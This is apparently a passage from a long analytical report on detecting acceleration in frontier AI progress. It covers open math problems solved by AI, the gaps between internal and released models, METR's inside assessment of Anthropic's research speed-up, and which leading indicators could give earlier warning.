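At that pace, 64 problems would be resolved in a year, 16 times the old record of four. Someone who had kept such a count from the start could have detected the change quickly. Even if four problems were usually resolved each year, the chance of four or more being resolved in a given quarter would be only about 2%. At the new rate, the fourth solution would have come after about three and a half weeks if the solutions were evenly spaced.

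The count reflects effort as well as capability. In September, 25 Fields medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark (Tao and colleagues, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). If companies target the best-known problems, a list of those problems will exaggerate how much AI has sped up mathematics as a whole. But the results don't seem to be limited to one easy type. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

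The benchmarks gave little idea of how large the jump was. Epoch AI's math index put GPT-6 Astra only about three months ahead of where its overall score put it, even though the number of solved problems rose 16-fold. Both can be true because a modest improvement at each step can turn almost no complete proofs into many, as in the earlier ten-step example.

No tracker appears to have forecast the wave, and even after it had begun, experts disagreed about what would follow. In late November, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science, was not far away. In December, Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

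### Which tests gave warning

In hacking, the most useful early sign came from a test that gave partial credit. By late March, public results showed that earlier models had got partway through The Last Ones, though none had finished it. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, which made it plausible that a model would complete the test within the next few generations. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only zeros. Zero Energy provided no early sign because AISI first used it on models that could already solve it.

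FrontierMath gave a longer warning, since its scores rose from 5% to the top over 14 months. They showed that models were getting much better at hard mathematics, but the benchmark's problems had known answers, and the scores didn't show how close a model was to solving an open problem. The only direct measure was the number of open problems resolved, which can't rise until the jump has happened.

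A warning about hacking also existed before April but wasn't public. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in February but didn't publish the new figure until May. If it had published the figure immediately, companies would have known, more than a month before Anthropic's announcement, that hacking ability was already growing faster than they had been told.

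## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

The public waited about three months for AISI's new estimate. It may wait longer to learn what internal models can do, which are models that developers use or test but have not released. Companies sometimes give the relevant dates afterwards, but those dates don't always refer to the same stage of a model's life cycle.

### Documented gaps

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Gap | Source of the dates |
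|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | 14 March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months | OpenAI |
| o1 | November 2023, an early project existed | 12 September 2024 | about 10 months | Start date inferred |
| OpenAI's math olympiad model | July 2025, results announced | planned for "several months" later | unknown | OpenAI, start date only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use began | 7 April 2026, partners only | 42 days | Anthropic |

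GPT-4 is the best documented case. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model finished training in August 2022 and that it had been testing and improving the model since then. The training that ended in August was therefore probably pretraining, and staff that month had an earlier version of the model than the one customers got in March 2023.

The ten-month figure for o1 is much less certain because it assumes that a project called Q* was an early form of o1. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, counts from November 2023, when Q* already existed, to the release of the first o1 models in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). TubeGraph's automated summary of an interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown dates the breakthrough to around October 2023, which would make the gap 11 months, but such summaries can easily get a date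 wrong.

In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls a newly trained model that beat all the team's earlier attempts on math tests and had begun to notice and correct its own mistakes, but he doesn't say when this happened. The model was a research prototype, so OpenAI spent at least part of the ten months turning it into a product.

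In July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In the thread, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Wei said OpenAI would release nothing with that level of math ability "for several months". His colleague Jerry Tworek thought a release by the end of the year was possible, about five and a half months after the announcement, according to The Decoder. Tworek later promised a "much better version" instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, so it is unclear which release to use when measuring the gap.

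For Mythos Preview, the gap runs from the start of internal use to release, and Anthropic gave both dates. The gap would be longer if measured from the end of training, as it was for GPT-4. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as other models that developers appear to have used internally before release.

### Time, capability and resources

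An internal model's lead over released ones can be larger in capability than in calendar time. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview six weeks before it was announced, when the company's best public model was Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the two models were about six months of progress apart on Anthropic's own index. Outsiders' estimates for Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview on trend, which would make the difference about two months of progress.

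The olympiad model could instead be an example of a long delay with a small gain. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the model solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The medal is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the model was.

A company can also get better results from the same model by using more computing power to run it. When ARC Prize tested o1 on 400 puzzles, the run took 70 hours, 140 times as long as the 30 minutes GPT-4o took. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes how o1's accuracy on a math exam rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to answer. If that amount were 10 percentage points on some test, a company that used 100 times as much computing power as its customers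 would score 20 points higher with a model they already had.

Impressive internal results are hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell how much came from a better model and how much from more thinking time. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the hosts say that within a year models went from reasoning for six seconds to reasoning for around 100 minutes, roughly a thousandfold increase.

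### What an unchanged delay hides

If progress is steady, the amount hidden from the public is simply

hidden progress = pace × delay

| Pace | 6-week delay | 4-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ECI points a year | 1.7 points | 5 points | 8.8 points |
| 30 ECI points a year | 3.5 points | 10 points | 17.5 points |

With a constant four-month release delay, doubling the pace of progress widens the gap between internal and released models from 5 points to 10. For comparison, Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

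The effect on time horizons is larger, because they grow exponentially. With a four-month delay, the best internal model's horizon would be 2.2 times the public one if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 4.7 times if they double every 1.8 months. For a public horizon of 40 hours, that would put the internal horizon at about 86 hours at the slower rate and 187 at the faster one.

The release delay also postpones detection. Suppose the pace of progress inside companies doubles on 1 January and every model comes out four months after it is ready. Public scores would look normal until May. In the earlier calculation, an analyst had an 89% chance of detecting a doubling after about six months of faster releases, so the analyst would typically know in early November. By then internal models would have gained 25 points since January instead of the expected 12.5.

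Shortening the delay between a model's internal use and its release can create a false alarm. If companies cut the delay by four months over the course of a year, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, and the pace appears to rise by a third. A lengthening delay makes progress look slower than it is.

Shorter delays before release could explain some of the acceleration since 2024, but probably not much. If the delay fell from ten months for o1 to six weeks for Mythos Preview, public progress between those releases would have looked about 46% faster than internal progress, which is well short of a doubling. The true effect was probably much smaller, because the ten months are measured from a prototype and the six weeks from a model in wide internal use.

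### Whether competition keeps the gap short

Buck argues that companies now release models fairly quickly because they compete so closely. OpenAI had a large lead when it held GPT-4 back for seven months, and Buck doubts it could hold back a leading model that long again. AI company employees mainly know their own company's secrets, and models from other companies can surprise them too. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was much better than most people at American AI companies seem to have expected.

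Buck guesses that, overall, a job at a frontier company would provide about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer. The estimate covers everything an employee learns, so it isn't an estimate of the release delay. Buck considers knowledge of safety practices more valuable than early knowledge of capabilities.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking, but it ranks only models that outsiders can test. Two companies with equally good released models could still have very different unreleased ones.

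AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues the opposite. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer has a strong reason to keep it private, because selling access would give competitors the same advantage. Google already had a coding assistant for its own engineers, trained on the company's private data. The commentary also reports that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. Many of these may have been minor variants, but lists of released models may still be very incomplete.

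In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. One participant described a compromise in which a company never releases its largest model but uses it to train cheaper ones for customers. The public would then see steady releases but could never test the best model.

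The disagreement is mostly about how close the race between AI companies will stay. A company that delays releasing a model loses customers unless it has a wide lead. Buck accepts this and expects the gap between internal and released models to grow if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to pull ahead.

### The 2026 releases

Most releases in 2026 fit Buck's view of the timing. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began. In June it released a newer model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI's pre-release tests, though the company may have used the model internally for much longer.

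Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, as AI Frontiers would have predicted, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's hacking skills. Limiting partners to cybersecurity work would also have protected a research advantage, though there is no sign that this was the purpose.

Restricted access became more common. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that in the first five months of 2026, companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK, but they released several other models only to selected organizations.

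The gap between public and restricted models can differ by subject. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but lifts the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5. A tracker that tests only Fable 5 could see a low hacking score and miss a jump that partners can already use through Mythos 5. Unless otherwise noted, the scores for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also come from tests with safeguards on.

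By November, the AI Frontiers view had more support. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate over whether to keep future frontier models internal. The sources were anonymous and the report gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. But by then internal models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard evidence of what they could do.

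Safety was again the main reason. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The length of the delay is harder to judge because some models are still unreleased. If the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May later became GPT-6 Astra, the gap was three to four months. If it was still unreleased in December, the gap had passed six months and was still growing. An average based only on released models leaves out such cases and so understates the typical delay.

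So competition seems to have kept delays short for the models that companies chose to sell, at least until the autumn. The capability gap probably grew by the end of the year, but faster internal progress could have widened it without longer delays. The release dates of the models Mills describes will be a much better test of whether companies have started holding models back for longer.

### What companies disclose

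Companies usually publish a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns about a system's capabilities around its release, but that it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems in the same way. The system card for Mythos Preview mostly covers the final version, although staff had been using earlier versions since February.

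The most capable model in Anthropic's regular risk report for February 2026 was Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview went into wide internal use that month. When Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. For Mythos Preview, it published that discussion with the April system card.

Outside testers may see a model earlier, but they often work under confidentiality agreements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge evidence that other readers could not see.

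Published evidence can also be too thin to support a company's conclusion. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk if it had seen only the evidence in the February report. It accepted the estimate partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating research in a key field. The lack of such reports is informative only once outsiders have used a model. METR also recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers and asked for other evidence that might give earlier signs of progress. It has since used inside access to study the pace of progress at Anthropic.

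### Gaps in the rules

Researchers don't agree on what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term for systems available only within the company that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines it by the work a model does, such as AI research or maintaining important company systems, so a public model counts too if staff use it for such work. Trackers need information about unreleased models to track hidden capability, and about how companies use all their models to track whether AI is speeding up research.

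Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in the rules as they stood in January 2026. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal use, assessments at fixed times don't suit models that keep changing, and regulators depend on companies to tell them which systems exist.

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | Information for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for itself, with a narrow research exemption | Detailed model reports when a model goes on the market |
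| California's SB 53 | Covered, but "extensively" and other key terms have no definition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, without the underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined terms | Similar summaries, plus a register of developers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | No enforcement until external release | Code and model weights on request, if regulators know which company to ask |

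Quarterly summaries could easily miss a short period of internal use. If reports are due every 91 days, a 42-day period like that of Mythos Preview has about a 46% chance of including a due date. At least one monthly report would always fall due during such a period, but if the reports stayed confidential, only the regulator would be warned.

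## A test with inside access: Anthropic's pace of progress in 2025–2026

Outsiders can rarely check public trackers against a developer's own data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing yet to such a check. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that can be graded. Epoch AI's public index had shown no such change at the frontier.

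### What METR could see

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

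Public trackers mainly lacked the scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. The public already knew that some of these models existed. By mid-August, Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", according to the SiliconANGLE headline *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Another, "Model 3 Early", was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) had written up its observations on it by 23 September, 47 days before they became public.

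METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models for this assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still disclose where a redaction mattered. It listed evidence it saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Full publication might not have settled the matter either, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

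One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, which gives it some reason to be lenient.

### How much faster

METR compared slopes before and after a breakpoint, as Ho and colleagues did. Scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, gives the newer pace as 29 points a year, which implies an older pace of about 15.

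The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices matter more:

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

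The estimates range from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the pace, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the ECI's long-standing problem of uneven units.

The result also depends on what counts as the normal pace. METR noted that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast.

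METR's overall judgment of "around twice" therefore rests on more than the AECI. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Readers can examine the range of AECI estimates, but not most of the evidence that led METR to prefer the middle of that range.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured. METR is unsure how well benchmark scores reflect wider real-world ability, and in its own tests, public models have done worse on tasks that need judgment. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least reliable.

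### Why the figure drops to 1.4

The estimate for all developers is much closer to what public trackers show, so it matters why it is lower. METR offered two readings.

The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so the AECI understates how good its models were in 2024 and 2025. Part of the later rise would then come from correcting that error, and 1.9 would be too high.

The second explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other companies' scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and including them could make the earlier pace look faster than it was. In that case, 1.9 is the better measure of Anthropic's own progress. Private tests that the companies could not have trained for could help decide between the two explanations. If the other companies' lead in 2024 and 2025 shrinks on those tests, the second explanation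 becomes more likely.

Another explanation doesn't require an error in anyone's scores. After METR's report came out, the forum user nostalgebraist argued in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 with the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The ordinary public ECI shows Anthropic's speedup.

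Suppose OpenAI's pace rose from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from 9 to 18 in late 2025. A tracker that follows whichever company is ahead would show the pace doubling in 2024. When Anthropic later took the lead, the tracker would show a rise only from 16 to 18, an eighth, so Anthropic's doubling would barely show on the chart most people look at.

The public scores are compatible with this account. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 2 points below Epoch AI's trend line. A company that had been further behind could easily end up there by catching up with a frontier moving at its usual pace.

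nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one OpenAI had in 2024, from large-scale reinforcement learning, and simply arrived later. If so, it says much less about AI speeding up AI research. The data for a single company are sparse, though, and two similar slopes don't prove that they have the same cause.

### What public data suggested

From public models alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that there was a jump at Mythos Preview and little other change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was always skeptical of that view but still considers it a valid claim to have made. He argues that the internal models rule it out. Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7, and adding the recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

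Timing explains much of the difficulty. The table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be under each explanation. It assumes an old pace of 15 points a year and a jump of 5.8 points, the size Anthropic's own index gave for Mythos Preview.

| Date | One jump in April 2026 | 1.9 times the pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 points | 6.8 points |
| July 2026 | 5.8 points | 10.1 points |
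| October 2026 | 5.8 points | 13.5 points |

The two explanations differ by only 1 point in April, far less than the error in a model's score, but by almost 8 points in October. METR saw newer unreleased models when such models could begin to distinguish the two explanations, and those models made a lasting change look more plausible.

An outside test in June showed no sign of a faster pace. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. A little extra information from Anthropic supported this judgment. METR later estimated that the acceleration had begun eight months before this test. The two judgments don't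 quite contradict each other, because a trend that includes Mythos Preview is steeper than the 2025 trend.

METR's public time horizons did not show a new acceleration in the autumn either. But the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models from several companies, so it can't rule out a change at one of them.

dprkay's redrawn charts support a mixture of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the slope also rises, to 1.63 times its earlier value. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. There are few models on the chart and their error bars are large, so the data can't settle when the change happened.

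dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the faster pace. The inside data were therefore useful mainly because they added more recent points to a short series. They didn't reveal a huge hidden lead, at least for those two models.

### What Anthropic said in public and in private

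Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private ones. The two differed partly in wording, and that wording affects whether a reader thinks progress has doubled.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| April | AI's effect is "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress | The public |
| August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The public |
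| August | The best estimate is just below 2, and "it seems plausible we do exceed" it | Anthropic and METR |
| Late September | The speed-up is at least 1.5 | The public |
| Early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration | The public |
| 5 November | METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast | The public |

The two August statements come from different versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The public sentence was not false, because in the private version, as Brinsa reports, the company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public had to wait about twelve weeks from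 mid-August to learn how close the private estimate was to two.

A factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating the work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The "may imminently meet" wording comes from the company's filing for a stock market listing that same week.

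METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an earlier possible date. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it 113 days later. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

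### What outsiders had expected

Most outside estimates of the speed-up were lower. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. The central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, but METR's low alternative of 1.3 would be at the top of it, so his forecast isn't clearly wrong.

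In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realized. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was less impressed because the companies had been saying much the same thing for months, and he was more surprised by how many people the report had surprised.

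One public estimate came close. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's disclosure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much

To allow for the computing power that research also needs, Kwa used the formula from Greenblatt that Tadepalli later adopted:

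research speed = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast

If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Kwa reached that figure four months earlier without inside access.

Some of that agreement is probably luck. Kwa stressed that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that AI may write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for this in Kwa's more detailed model gives researcher output of 1.8 to 2.1 times the old level, which implies that research is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

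By Cotra's reasoning, doubling the pace requires a much larger boost to labor. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so without faster compute growth, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, researchers must be about 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because new ideas also become harder to find. By that standard, Kwa's 2.8 would not have been nearly enough.

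Anthropic's employees reported a figure closer to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, if employees really were 12 times as fast, research would be almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

### Whether AI caused it

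METR confidently ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic's training compute had started to grow faster. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was causing most of it, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. METR described the 80% figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty.

AI could have this effect by letting researchers try more experiments. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen early signs of this.

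Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favored a specific non-AI explanation, but the key words are redacted in the passage dprkay quotes from the report, so readers can't tell whether it was large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, or something else. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

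Tadepalli argued in late November that AI's share is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the faster progress then comes from the added compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use compute too. But the disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting progress could count as an indirect effect of AI.

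The share affects whether the acceleration will last, because a one-time gain from reinforcement learning or hiring may not continue, while better models could speed up work on their successors. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later.

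### How late a reader of public trackers would have been

If Anthropic's pace of progress changed in October 2025, it took 13 months for the public to get a detailed estimate, which relied on inside access. A public tracker could probably have reported the change sooner if its staff had followed each company separately.

Anthropic released a more capable model about every nine weeks from November 2025 to June 2026. Suppose its pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year and its scores varied around the trend as much as those of other record-setting models. By the formula used earlier for frontier models, an analyst who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the change with the third model. That model was Mythos Preview, so with a typical reporting lag the alarm would have come in late April. Epoch AI apparently had no official overall score for Mythos Preview,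 so the analyst might have had to wait for Fable 5, which would have delayed the alarm until late June. Either date is more than four months before METR's report.

Even then, the analyst could not have distinguished a jump from a lasting acceleration, and neither could Anthropic in April. An alarm in the spring would have justified asking Anthropic for more data, but it would have been weak evidence that the new pace would last.

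Public trackers seem to have detected Anthropic's progress late rather than missed it. The relevant scores were mostly public, but the standard charts combined them with other companies' scores, and the most recent models were missing. No tracker could have measured how much of the speed-up came from AI, because benchmark scores don't show how a company did its research.

The evidence is mixed on whether progress has accelerated across the frontier as a whole. METR's figure of 1.4 suggests a modest acceleration, while Epoch AI's September data and METR's time horizons are consistent with the pace since 2024. Epoch AI had linked its April finding of an acceleration to reasoning models, but it doesn't appear to have responded directly to METR's assessment in print by early December.

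Released models should help settle the question fairly soon. If Anthropic's models keep improving by 29 points a year while Epoch AI's trend line rises by 15, Anthropic will gain about 14 points a year on the line. Starting 2 points below the line in September 2026, its best public model should rise above Epoch AI's 90% range around the end of March 2027. This assumes that the two indices keep similar scales and that Anthropic doesn't hold its models back for longer.

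## Which earlier signals would help

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before a capability change shows up in public scores. Anthropic had several in 2025 and 2026, and METR used some of them to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled. The table compares the main candidates.

| Signal | How early it moves | Noise | How a company could distort it | Who holds the data |
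|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of internal models, published on a fixed schedule | 2 to 4 months before public scores | Several points per model | Choosing which models and tests count | The company |
| Pretraining loss | When pretraining ends, often months before release | Low, but misses gains from later training | Changing the test text | The company |
| Split of compute between research and customers | Before the research produces a model | Low, but only loosely tied to capability | Relabeling research as something else | The company |
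| Staff use of AI and research speedup | Possibly before the faster research produces a model | High | Wording surveys favorably, rewarding volume of code | The company |
| Solutions to open problems | Sometimes months before release | High, because successes are rare and depend on effort | Choosing what to attempt and when to publish | Anyone, once a solution is out |
| Evaluators working inside the company | As early as the data they see, plus the time to write and clear a report | Depends on the data | Refusing requests, redacting findings | Evaluators, on the company's terms |

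The earliest signals are mostly the hardest to convert into an estimate of capability. Internal scores give less warning but need no conversion, so they are probably the most useful.

### Scores of internal models

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 AECI points ahead of its best public one from late February to late September 2026. That is about nine weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, or 17 weeks at the older pace of 15. If Anthropic had published a monthly score for the best model most of its staff could use, the score would have come out on average about two weeks after staff got the model, which is still 7 to 15 weeks before the public release.

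The fixed schedule matters because a company that chooses its own dates can wait until a surprising result looks normal. A rule would also have to specify which model counts. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, a date that is harder to dispute than the end of training.

Pretraining loss is available even earlier. OpenAI would have known GPT-4's loss about seven months before release. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the trend in its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open math problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

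Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on the AECI and o1 scores 142.5. So a public chart of OpenAI's loss would have given no warning of the biggest change in 2024, the arrival of reasoning models. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so readers can use it only to follow trends within a company, not to compare levels between companies.

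### How a company divides its compute

A shift of chips from serving customers to research should show up before the research produces a better model. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record the chip-hours and type of every computing job in a database and publish the totals. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

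If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 19% for capabilities research might actually be using 25%. By the equation Tadepalli uses, the extra compute would make software progress about 13% faster, which is a small error for anyone looking for a doubling.

The main difficulty is that companies can relabel capabilities research, since the same experiment can often pass as safety work or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities research. Counting everything would be simplest and hardest to game, but they want companies to be free to spend compute on safety and outside access. For detecting jumps, a consistent definition matters more than a perfect one, because a constant error doesn't create or hide a change.

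### Hard problems outside the standard tests

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and mathematicians could check the result before anyone outside the company could use the model. Results like this are among the hardest signals to fake. But the number of solved problems can change even when the model doesn't, because a company can devote more effort to famous problems or hold a proof back. A list of problems chosen in advance would help, especially if companies also reported their budgets and failed attempts, since three solutions from 30 attempts would mean something quite different from three from 3,000.

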